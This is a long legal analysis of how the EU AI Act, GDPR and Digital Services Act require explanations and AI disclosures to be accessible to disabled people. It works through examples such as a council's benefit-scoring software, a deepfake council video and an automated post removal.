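Guidance on interpretation matters because people easily misread explanations of AI outputs. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), a bank advises a loan applicant with $4,000 in her account to reapply once she has $14,000. She will naturally assume that saving more than $14,000 would also work and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she is older, but with a complex model either assumption may be false.

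The paper proposes adding a card to each explanation that states what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. In a test case built on German credit data, the card contained advice for an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, with warnings that this would work only if she did not open a checking account and that a new job might change the result. A vendor could put similar warnings in its instructions to the council. Because the cards are written in sentences, a screen reader could handle them better than the usual charts, although the paper is not about accessibility.

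Article 13 probably does not entitle a blind caseworker to instructions she can use, because it seems to use "accessible" in the looser sense. The broad reading of Article 16(l) would require the vendor to follow the European Accessibility Act's technical requirements, which cover both a product and its instructions. For example, a manufacturer must make the instructions available through more than one sensory channel. Under the narrow reading, no accessibility rule would apply to the instructions.

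### From the employer to its workers

Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk AI system before using it at work. For example, a warehouse firm must do this before it uses software that allocates shifts according to how fast each person has been picking items.

The AI Act sets no accessibility requirements for this notice. The firm follows national law and practice on informing workers, where such rules exist. If it pins a sheet to the canteen noticeboard, a blind picker can ask for another format as a reasonable accommodation under employment law, but she first has to learn that the sheet exists, perhaps from her union representative. The Web Accessibility Directive does apply when a public employer posts the notice on an intranet published since September 2019.

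### From the deployer to the person it assesses

Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. The benefit claimant, for example, should be told that software scored her claim. The article does not specify what else the notice should contain, but Recital 93 suggests that it should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions involved and the right to an explanation.

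This is probably the most important notice in the Act for a disabled claimant, but the Act attaches no accessibility rule to it. The accessibility rule in Article 50(5) covers only the information required by Article 50. If the council also runs a chatbot on its claims portal, the notice that the chatbot is an AI system must therefore meet the applicable accessibility requirements. The Act does not require the same of the notice that software is scoring her claim, and there is no obvious reason for the difference.

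The two accessibility directives fill part of the gap. They cover the council's notice if the council posts it on its portal but not if it sends a letter, and they do not cover a private employer's notice to job applicants. A bank's notice that it uses AI to score a customer's credit is better covered, because the European Accessibility Act lists consumer banking. That directive requires banks to give disabled customers understandable information, in language no harder than level B2 (upper intermediate) on the Council of Europe's scale. *The Understandability of Accessible Consumer Banking Services Disclosures* (Tjon Akon, 2025) examines this requirement, which is especially relevant to neurodivergent people. A credit-scoring notice probably has to meet it, since the notice is information about the bank's service.

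### The four duties in Article 50

Article 50 applies to certain AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. The table sets out its four duties.

| Paragraph | Who must act | What people should be able to find out | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots | That they are dealing with an AI system | It is obvious; some law-enforcement systems |
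| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | That the output is artificial, by means of a mark that software can read | Standard editing aids; tools that do not substantially alter the user's input; some law-enforcement systems |
| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | That the system is operating | Some law-enforcement systems |
| 50(4) | Deployers that produce deepfakes, or publish AI text on matters of public interest | That AI generated or altered the content | Text that someone has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for; some law-enforcement uses; lighter rules for art and satire |

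Under Article 50(1), people need not be told that they are interacting with an AI system if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception could disadvantage disabled people. A cartoon robot beside the chat window may make it obvious to sighted users, while a blind user hears only the text of the conversation. Recital 132, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, asks providers to take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant to interact with them. The provider of a chatbot for the general public would therefore be unwise to rely on a picture to show that it is an AI system.

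The marks required by Article 50(2) are hidden in the file, so people can't see or hear them and need a detection tool to find them. In principle this could suit blind people unusually well, since a screen reader could detect the mark and announce it, but Article 50 doesn't require makers of screen readers or web browsers to build this in.

Article 50(3) requires notice to people exposed to systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into categories such as age or sex. These people may never interact with the system through a screen, so the notice will often be a physical sign.

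### What "applicable" means

Article 50(5) requires all this information to be clear and distinguishable, to reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure, and to "conform to the applicable accessibility requirements".

Suppose a shop installs a camera that sorts customers by apparent age and sex, and announces this on a printed sign at the entrance. A blind customer walks past without knowing the sign is there. Neither accessibility directive covers signs in a private shop, so it is unclear at first sight which accessibility requirement could be "applicable".

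Recital 132 supports the customer. Directly after a passage about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, it states that such notices "should be provided in accessible formats for persons with disabilities", and it makes no exception for services outside the two directives.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a narrower view. Companies must check whether rules such as the two directives cover their product, service or content, and if so, make the notice accessible as those rules require. According to the guidelines, Article 50 itself "does not impose distinct or additional accessibility requirements". This is probably the correct reading, since the word "applicable" would otherwise have no purpose and Recital 132, like Recital 80, cannot add a duty. The guidelines mention the directives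 only as examples, so other laws can also count, such as national accessibility laws or the EU rules that require broadcasters to make their programmes progressively more accessible.

But the shop still has to make its notice "clear", which the Commission interprets broadly. Under its guidelines, information is clear if it is noticeable, easy to understand and accessible for the person concerned, "including persons with disabilities". If the audience can be expected to include disabled people, they must also be able to understand the information easily. Any shop open to the public can expect blind customers, so on this view a printed sign alone is not enough. The shop can choose how to make the notice accessible, for example with a recorded announcement at the door, and no technical standard applies to the result.

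The Commission probably meant that accessibility requirements are detailed technical rules, while clarity concerns whether the message reaches people. That reading would answer a company that might object that the Commission requires under "clear" what it rules out under "applicable". But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree. Until it rules, a service outside both directives should probably assume that its notices have to reach disabled people in some way.

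Under the guidelines, when the target audience includes children, notices must also be easily accessible to all children, including those with disabilities or additional accessibility needs. This too applies whether or not either directive does.

### Whether the guidelines are final

The Commission published the final text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, replacing a draft from May. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, expects national authorities to use it as their main reference.

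In July, the European Commission (2026) approved only the content of the guidelines, explaining in a covering communication that it would formally adopt them once all the translations were ready. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted but offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, so it is unclear whether formal adoption is complete. The Commission plans to revise the guidelines as it gains experience with Article 50.

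The European Commission runs a website that helps companies understand the AI Act. In an accessibility statement of September 2025, the Commission acknowledged that the site did not comply with EN 301 549.

### The code of practice

A separate code of practice explains how to mark and label AI-generated content. It covers only Articles 50(2) and 50(4), not the rules on chatbots or emotion recognition. Six independent experts drafted it, and the final version appeared on 10 June 2026. According to the web page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code is voluntary, adds no obligations beyond those in the Act and will be reviewed at least every two years.

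The code still carries considerable weight. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Reed Smith, another law firm. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. The Commission expects everyone else to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the code's.

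*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses disabled users in both of its parts. Providers that sign it must offer tools for detecting the hidden marks in AI-generated content. Where EU accessibility law applies, disabled people must be able to use the screens that show the results.

Deployers that sign the code must make their labels accessible in accordance with EU law. The code lists measures that this includes:

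- audio description or another alternative to a visual label
- touch signals for audio-only content, such as a vibration before a deepfake recording begins
- high-contrast labels that work with screen readers and for people with colour vision deficiencies
- labels that assistive technologies can detect

These measures are more specific than anything in the guidelines. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, welcomed the stronger references to accessibility.

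However, the list does not settle what "applicable" means. It explains what accessible disclosure means "in accordance with applicable Union law", so a signatory outside both directives could argue that the list does not bind it. The code's recitals support the opposite reading, because they call for labels that everyone can perceive, including disabled people. For artistic and satirical deepfakes, the code requires disclosure that is accessible to "all natural persons" and does not mention applicable law. A satirical deepfake may therefore come under a broader accessibility commitment than a company's advertisement, though this difference is surely unintended.

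The code also provides three free EU icons that deployers can use as labels: one for fully generated content, one for modified content and a basic one. In user tests in several member states, icons that included a word such as "modified" were noticeably clearer than those without one. The code's description of the tests does not mention whether any participants were disabled. An audio version of the icon is planned but did not exist when the code came out. Until it is available, signatories can use a spoken disclaimer, or a short sound of their own if they explain to the public what it means.

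### An "AI-generated" icon on a video

Suppose a town council publishes a video on its website in which the mayor explains a change to housing benefit. The mayor approved the script but was never filmed, and AI generated her face and voice. The video is a deepfake under the Act because it would falsely appear authentic. The council displays the EU icon for fully generated content in the top right-hand corner throughout the video.

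If a video convincingly imitates a mayor's voice and the only disclosure is an icon in the picture, a blind viewer will hear the imitation but miss the disclosure, because her screen reader has no text to read.

A deaf viewer can see from the icon that AI generated the video. If the council also explains in the soundtrack which parts are artificial, he will miss the explanation unless it is captioned. The problem would be worse if the council had filmed the real mayor and replaced only her voice. The icon would show that AI had modified the video, but he could not tell that the change was to her voice.

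The council could fix this with one sentence, such as "AI generated the mayor's face and voice in this video". A narrator should speak it at the start and after any interruption, and the captions should include it. It should also appear as ordinary text before the play button, so that a screen reader reaches it before the video starts. A deafblind viewer, who can use neither the icon nor the soundtrack, can read this text on a braille display.

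The icon also has to stay, because under the code a spoken notice on a visual deepfake can only supplement a visible label. The code also prefers labels embedded in the content itself. An embedded icon stays with the video when someone downloads and shares it, while text on the council's page does not. A blind person who receives the video through a messaging app therefore depends on the spoken notice, and a deafblind person may get no notice at all unless the sender passes on the text.

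The Web Accessibility Directive applies to this video because it is on the council's website. EN 301 549 requires recorded video to have captions and an audio description of important visual information. A legally required label is surely important, so the icon alone would probably fail the standard.

If a private tenants' association made the video and posted it on a social network, the association would still have to label it, but the two directives probably would not apply. The argument for a spoken notice would depend on the Commission's interpretation of "clear". The network would not be responsible under Article 50(4) for merely hosting the video, though the guidelines encourage platforms to preserve labels. If one tenant made the video as a private hobby, Article 50(4) would not require a label, because someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer.

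### Dates

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, including to systems already on the market. The only extension gave providers of generators on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks required by Article 50(2). An older chatbot that also generates images has therefore had to identify itself as AI since August.

Deployers do not have to go back and label deepfakes they made, or AI-generated text they published, before 2 August 2026. If they generated text before that date but published it afterwards, they must label it unless an exception applies.

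Articles 13 and 26 apply later, along with the other high-risk duties, starting in December 2027 for new Annex III systems. Until then, the AI Act doesn't require the council to tell a claimant that software scored her claim, although a chatbot on the council's portal has to identify itself as AI. Data protection law already requires some notice of fully automated decisions, but the council's caseworkers make the final decision, so that rule may not help her.

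## Explaining an individual decision to a disabled person

If a council refuses a claim that software scored, EU law offers the claimant two possible routes to an explanation. They are Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers certain decisions made with high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Neither specifies how to explain a decision to a disabled person, so a blind claimant has to rely on general words such as "clear" and "intelligible".

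### Which decisions Article 86 covers

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, a person has a right to an explanation under Article 86 if four conditions hold:

- A deployer has made a decision about her.
- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure such as water or road traffic.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
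- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on what the person herself thinks, so a council would struggle to refuse an explanation by arguing that its decision did her no harm.

Article 86 applies even when the software does not make the decision alone, for example when a caseworker reads its score and then refuses the claim. Recital 171 describes the right a little more narrowly, as covering decisions based "mainly" on a system's output. A refusal for an unrelated reason, such as a missing signature, probably falls outside the right, even if the caseworker saw the score.

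The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover AI in regulated products, even high-risk AI, unless Annex III also lists the system. If a hospital relies on an unlisted AI medical device to decide that a patient is unsuitable for an implant, she has no right to an explanation under that article. This gap matters more to disabled people than to most, because many of them depend heavily on medical decisions.

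### What the council must explain

The deployer owes the explanation, so the claimant asks the council and not the software company. She has to ask, because the council need not volunteer anything under this article. The council must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things:

- **The role of the AI system in the procedure.** The council should tell her whether the score decided the claim, put it in a queue for closer checks or was one item in a caseworker's file.
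- **The main elements of the decision.** These are the facts and rules on which the refusal turned, such as a mismatch between her declared income and a tax record.

According to Recital 171, the explanation required by Article 86 should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so a letter that gives only "a low eligibility score" as the reason would not be enough. Article 86 does not require the council to explain how the model works internally, and it sets no deadline for answering.

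The council may not know why the software produced a particular score. It depends on the vendor's instructions, which under Article 13 must include information on explaining outputs only "where applicable". Günther and colleagues suggest that vendors could supply explanation cards, which deployers could use to write their Article 86 answers. A council that wants these cards would be wise to ask for them in the contract.

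### No accessibility clause

Like the notice duty in Article 26(11), Article 86 has no accessibility clause of the kind found in Article 50(5).

A blind claimant's best argument for an accessible explanation under Article 86 is that the explanation must be "clear", a word the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 interpret as including accessibility for disabled people. It would be odd for the same word to require less in Article 86, where more is at stake. But the guidelines concern only Article 50, and a council could reply that legislators knew how to require accessibility and did not do so in Article 86.

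The Web Accessibility Directive covers an explanation that the council publishes on its portal. If the scoring software generates the explanation, the broad reading of Article 16(l) would require the vendor to make it accessible. An explanation that a caseworker types is not part of the system, so Article 16(l) would not cover it on either reading.

### When other EU law takes priority

Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies "only to the extent that" EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. This wording suggests that a claimant who can get part of an explanation under the GDPR could still use Article 86 for the rest.

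Credit is a good example of an area with its own rule. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask a lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. The European Accessibility Act also covers consumer banking, so a blind person refused a loan has a considerably better claim to an accessible explanation than a blind person refused a benefit. (The statements of reasons that online platforms owe their users are a separate duty under the Digital Services Act.)

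Article 86(2) also allows exceptions under EU law or under national law that complies with it. For example, a member state might restrict explanations that would reveal how an authority detects fraud.

### A right that has started without its subject

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page on a popular unofficial website about the Act. The July 2026 amendment did not change this date, but it postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Those rules were also due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027.

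It is therefore unclear whether any "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" legally exists yet. A claimant could argue that Annex III has been in the Act since 2024, that its title calls the listed systems high-risk, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 but did not. The council could answer that a system becomes high-risk only through Article 6, which does not yet apply to it. Article 6 also exempts systems that perform minor tasks, so applying Article 86 without Article 6 would cover systems that legislators meant to exclude.

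The council probably has the better argument, mainly because the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) covers "operators", which includes deployers. Every Annex III system in use today counts as an older system. Read literally, Article 111(2) means the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 86, do not yet bind the council.

The exemption will also continue after December 2027. If the council keeps its current scoring software, it may not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030, and a private employer using an older hiring test might never owe one. Someone who wants an explanation now should use the GDPR.

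### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

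Under Article 22(4), these decisions also cannot be based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. This restriction is important for disabled people because software that scores disability benefits could hardly avoid using health data.

When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, must provide this information.

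Under the CJEU's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as *SCHUFA*, this may also help a claimant whose refusal came from a caseworker, even though such a decision does not seem solely automated. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not tell her which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

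The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender might have had to explain the decision but generally lacked the information to do so, and SCHUFA, which had the information, would not have had to explain it.

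Unlike the lender, the council runs the scoring software itself and is probably the controller for both the score and the refusal, so the gap between two organisations is less of a concern. But the main reason for the ruling was that the score largely settled the outcome, and this applies equally to a council whose caseworkers refuse nearly every low-scoring claim. A claimant should probably ask how often caseworkers depart from the score, although the judgment does not set a percentage at which reliance becomes "strong".

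If caseworkers exercise real judgment, Article 22 probably does not apply. In that case, the claimant would depend mostly on national administrative law until Article 86 takes effect for the council's software. National law commonly requires authorities to give reasons for a refusal.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU defined the explanation more closely in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company that made the assessment told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

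An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. For this kind of profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

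According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". This helps disabled people because it makes understanding part of the duty. A council has not complied if it sends a technically complete explanation that the claimant cannot understand.

### When a company pleads trade secrets

The Austrian company also argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this, since it generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party.

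The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule. If a controller believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person can see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but she should receive at least some information.

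So the council could not simply reply that its contract with the vendor is confidential. The Austrian rule protected third parties' secrets as well as the data controller's own, and the Court rejected it without distinguishing between them. But the claimant may never see the disputed material herself, and the process can be very slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the phone customer had not received a proper explanation, and the case was still in the courts when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

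The judgment concerns the GDPR, and Article 86 of the AI Act has no equivalent procedure. Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle under Article 86, because a council can usually describe the software's role and the main reasons for a refusal without revealing how the model works.

### Whether "easily accessible" includes disability formats

Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires controllers to give people this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", using clear and plain language. "Easily accessible" probably means easy to find here, rather than usable by disabled people. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that people should not have to hunt for the information. Recital 58 also recommends "visualisation" where appropriate, which could make the information harder for a blind reader to use.

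"Intelligible" is a more promising word. The same guidelines advise organisations to take disabled users into account when deciding how to be transparent. In later guidelines on the right of access, the authorities interpret "intelligible" in light of any special needs the controller knows the person has. The CJEU has also said that Article 12(1) is meant to ensure that the person can "fully" understand the information. A letter sent as an image that a screen reader cannot read does not achieve this for someone who relies on one.

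The Court has not ruled on formats for disabled people, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not mention them. But a claimant who tells the council she is blind and then receives a scanned chart has a good argument that the council has breached Article 12. Her argument is weaker if she has not told the council she is blind. Article 12 also lets controllers give information orally if the person asks and they have confirmed the person's identity, which could suit someone who finds written documents difficult.

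| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, even if a person decides | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing, including some scores on which others rely strongly |
| Who must explain | Deployer | Controller |
| What to explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
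| Form | "Clear and meaningful" | "Concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" |
| Trade secrets | No specific rule | An authority or court decides case by case |
| Usable from | Probably December 2027 for new systems; August 2030 for unchanged older systems intended for public authorities | May 2018 |

### Pending changes to the GDPR

On 19 November, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate package from the one that amended the AI Act. Agence Europe reported this under the headline *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*, although the package was only a proposal. One change would have made it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception in Article 22 by allowing automated decisions even when a person could have made them.

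The Council, which represents member states' governments, seems to have dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise text removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, also reported that the proposal was gone. The Council was still revising its text in May, as the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) shows, and the European Parliament also has to agree to any amendment.

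Another part of the Commission's proposal could matter more to a benefit claimant. It would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If this were adopted, a council might argue that a claimant who wanted an explanation to use in her appeal was abusing the right. The argument would be weak, since the CJEU sees helping people contest decisions as the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h), but it could cause delay.

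### What research shows about formats

By law, explanations are meant to be understandable, but there is little evidence on which formats work for disabled people. Only one study in the review by Peixoto and colleagues included people with a visual impairment. These participants rated how much the impairment affected their sight, and the study reported no sign that it had biased the results. The study gave few details of how they were accommodated.

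Peixoto and colleagues also built a prototype web application that predicts road traffic from sensor data. They designed it for an imaginary user, Caroline, a 45-year-old traffic manager who has been blind since birth. Experts from the Canadian National Institute for the Blind helped create her. The application explained each prediction in four ways, using a simplified and a detailed version of both LIME and SHAP.

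Six accessibility experts tried it first. They mainly recommended adding a written description to each chart. The researchers also improved the colour contrast and added keyboard navigation and sounds to the detailed SHAP chart. Then they invited people with sight loss to a one-hour online session. Ten signed up and four came, but one left because of technical problems. The remaining three were two blind participants and one with low vision who used a magnifier.

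All three thought that the detailed explanations contained more information but that the simplified ones gave a better overall understanding. They preferred paragraphs or simple points to complex charts, and found tables hard to picture even when the screen reader announced the row headings. One said that the detailed LIME table was readable but that the significance of its information was often unclear. The description of that explanation gives importance scores of 1778.71 for "occupancy" and 1336.19 for "speed", which a screen reader can read aloud but most listeners would not know how to interpret.

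One session with three people can reveal problems but cannot show which format works best, as the researchers acknowledge. The session also relied on participants' opinions, including their guesses about what Caroline would prefer, and did not test whether they understood the explanations. Caroline is a professional checking a traffic forecast, whereas a claimant reading about her own refused benefit may be anxious, know nothing about the software and need to act before a deadline.

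In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli and colleagues (2024) asked people with and without intellectual disabilities to read German texts on a tablet, some of them simplified by people and others by software. For readers with intellectual disabilities, comprehension questions were the most reliable measure of how comprehensible a text was. The texts did not explain automated decisions, but the finding probably applies to letters that do, so a council should ask test readers what a letter means and what they would do next, as well as whether they found it clear.

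Deaf people who mainly use a sign language may need a signed explanation. For many of them, the written national language is a second language, so a text version that suits a blind claimant may be difficult. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines require sign language only at their strictest level, AAA, and only for the soundtrack of recorded video, not for text.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) gives councils a reason for caution about letting a language model write each claimant's explanation in the format she needs. It compared five models' explanations of decisions about hiring, credit, medical triage and legal risk, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the person's apparent gender, race, age or religion. Within a pair, the explanations differed on average by about 30 words and two school grades of reading difficulty. Telling the models to give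 everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations did not significantly reduce the differences in style.

Veldanda's main test was whether the size of the differences was greater than zero. Almost any change in wording produces a difference of some size, so the test cannot show that the models treated one group worse. The study also did not include disability. Still, a council that mentions a claimant's disability in its prompt should check whether the model changes the reasons as well as the language. A language model asked to explain another program's score may also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score.

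### One refusal in three formats

Suppose the council's software scores housing benefit claims out of 100, and caseworkers normally refuse claims that score below 60. The average claim scores 65. One claimant scores 41, and the council sends her a bar chart of the following effects, which the software calculated with SHAP:

| Factor | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Declared income does not match tax record | −18 |
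| Savings close to the limit | −9 |
| Gap in address history | −4 |
| Size of household | +5 |
| Disability-related costs | +2 |

SHAP assigns each factor a share of the difference between a person's score and the average score. Adding these shares to the average of 65 gives this person's score: 65 − 18 − 9 − 4 + 5 + 2 = 41.

A sighted claimant can see at once from the chart that the income mismatch matters most, because its bar is twice as long as the next. A blind claimant gets nothing from the chart if it is only an image. Even a sighted claimant may misinterpret it and reason that without the mismatch she would regain 18 points, reach 59 and still fail, so there would be no point in appealing.

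That would be a mistake, because the bars measure distance from the average claim. Most people's records match, and a match adds three points in this software. With matching records she would have scored 41 + 18 + 3 = 62, enough to pass. But this sum is valid only if each factor affects the score independently. If savings count more heavily against a claim when income records do not match, correcting the income record would change the savings bar too. Günther and colleagues show how such a chart can mislead, using a model that predicts heart disease. A SHAP chart seemed to show risk rising with age, but the patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased her age in the model.

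For a screen reader, the council could rewrite the chart as ordered text:

> We refused your claim for housing benefit. Software gave it a score of 41 out of 100, and we normally refuse claims that score below 60. A caseworker then reviewed the claim and refused it. Three things lowered your score. The income you declared does not match your tax record (18 points). Your savings are close to the limit (9 points). We do not have your address for part of last year (4 points). The size of your household raised your score by 5 points, and your disability-related costs raised it by 2. If your income and tax record had matched, and nothing else had changed, your score would have been 62.

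This version explains the software's role and the main reasons, as Article 86 requires, and its last sentence follows the CJEU's suggestion about different data. The council cannot read the figure of 62 off the chart, so it must rerun the software to get it. The text loses the chart's immediate visual comparison, because a listener hears one number at a time and has to remember the earlier ones. Putting the reasons in order helps, and so does a properly coded list, which lets her jump between items. The text also omits the average score of 65, so an adviser could no longer check that the effects add up.

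For a claimant with an intellectual disability, the council could write an easy-to-read version. This is a style with short sentences, common words and one idea at a time:

> We said no to your housing benefit. A computer program checked your claim. Then a person at the council checked it too. You told us how much money you get. The tax office told us a different amount. This is the main reason we said no. One of the amounts may be wrong. You can ask us to check again. You must ask before 30 June. Maria can help you. Her phone number is at the top of this letter.

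The easy-to-read letter is the only one of the three that includes the claimant's next steps, but it leaves out most of the decision. She would not learn that her savings and address history counted against her, so she would have no reason to correct the council's record of her savings if it is wrong. She also would not learn that the council used information about her disability, although the CJEU expects people to be able to understand which of their data a system used. On its own, this version might therefore be too incomplete to satisfy either Article 86 or the GDPR.

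The council can avoid most of these losses by sending the full text with the easy-to-read letter. The claimant can start with the short version, and a relative or adviser can use the longer one to prepare an appeal. Inclusion Europe, an organisation of people with intellectual disabilities and their families, also advises involving people with intellectual disabilities in writing easy-to-read texts. They may well notice problems that the council's staff have missed, for example that a reader could take "One of the amounts may be wrong" as an accusation of lying.

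## The Digital Services Act: transparency duties and a voluntary accessibility code

Suppose the blind woman who was refused housing benefit by the council writes in a local group on a very large social network: "I'm blind, and the council treated me like a useless cripple." The network's filter detects a slur, classifies the post as hate speech and removes it within seconds, before anyone at the company has read it.

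The Digital Services Act allows platforms to remove posts automatically. It gives the woman a right to know what happened and several ways to contest the removal, but it has no binding accessibility rule for the notices and forms she will need.

### The terms and the statement of reasons

Article 14 requires the network to explain in its terms and conditions what it restricts and how, including through "algorithmic decision-making" and human review. The text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union requires these terms to be in clear, plain and intelligible language, and very large platforms must add a concise summary. Under Article 14(4), the network must enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for users' fundamental rights. A platform can ban slurs, but it would struggle to defend a filter that removes every post containing the word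 "cripple", regardless of who wrote it or why.

Once the network removes the post, Article 17 requires it to send her a statement of reasons, provided it has her electronic contact details. She must receive it no later than the date of the removal. It must cover:

- what the network did and, where relevant, where and for how long the restriction applies
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on a report from someone else
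- any use of automated means to find the post or to decide what to do with it
- the law or contract term that the post allegedly broke, and why
- how she can contest the decision

The same duty applies when a platform suspends an account, stops payments to a user or demotes a post by showing it to fewer people.

The statement therefore gives her transparency and some explainability. She should learn that a filter was involved and why the network considers her post hate speech. The Act does not specifically require the network to name the word that triggered the filter, but the statement must be as precise as reasonably possible, and identifying the word would usually be easy in a case like this.

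The best argument for an accessible format also comes from Article 17(4). The statement must be "clear and easily comprehensible" and must reasonably allow "the recipient of the service concerned" to use the available means of redress. The second phrase refers to the particular user, who cannot contest the decision if the network gives its reasons only in a pop-up that her screen reader skips.

The network could reply that accessible notices cannot be compulsory under Article 17 because legislators dealt with them in Article 47, which is voluntary. A court could probably give both articles a purpose. Article 17 would require that this user can understand her statement, and a code under Article 47 would set technical rules for all users' statements. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the AI Act interpret the word "clear" similarly.

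### Contesting the removal

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the network, electronically and free of charge. The period starts on the day the network informs her of its decision, so she could argue that a notice she could not read did not start it.

The complaint system must be "easy to access" and "user-friendly". It is neither for a user who cannot see the pictures if it opens with a picture puzzle to prove she is human and offers no audio version. Article 12 may offer a way round this, because it requires every online intermediary to have a contact point where users can choose how to communicate, and these means cannot rely solely on automated tools.

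Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision on her complaint, and the network cannot decide it solely by automated means. A moderator who reads the post would probably see at once that she was describing how the council had treated her. But the Act does not define supervision, so it is unclear whether a company would comply if its staff merely approved hundreds of software-proposed outcomes an hour.

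She can also take the dispute to an outside body under Article 21, even if she has not complained to the network first. A national authority certifies these bodies, and she can choose any that handles this kind of dispute. The process is free for her or costs a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. If she wins, the network pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she does not have to pay the network's costs unless she manifestly acted in bad faith.

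The network must engage with the process in good faith, but the outcome does not bind it. She can still go to court at any stage.

To be certified, a dispute body must offer a procedure that is "easily accessible" online. "Accessible" here seems to mean easy to reach rather than usable by disabled people, because the Act goes on to describe starting a case and submitting documents electronically. A body could meet all the conditions for certification with a website that a blind user cannot operate.

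Small companies have fewer of these duties. Every hosting service has to give reasons under Article 17, but Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to platforms run by firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A small forum for disabled people would have to explain why it removed a post, but it would not need a complaint system.

### Evidence on the moderation of disability content

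Research suggests that automated filters misjudge language about disability in both directions, flagging harmless posts and missing abuse.

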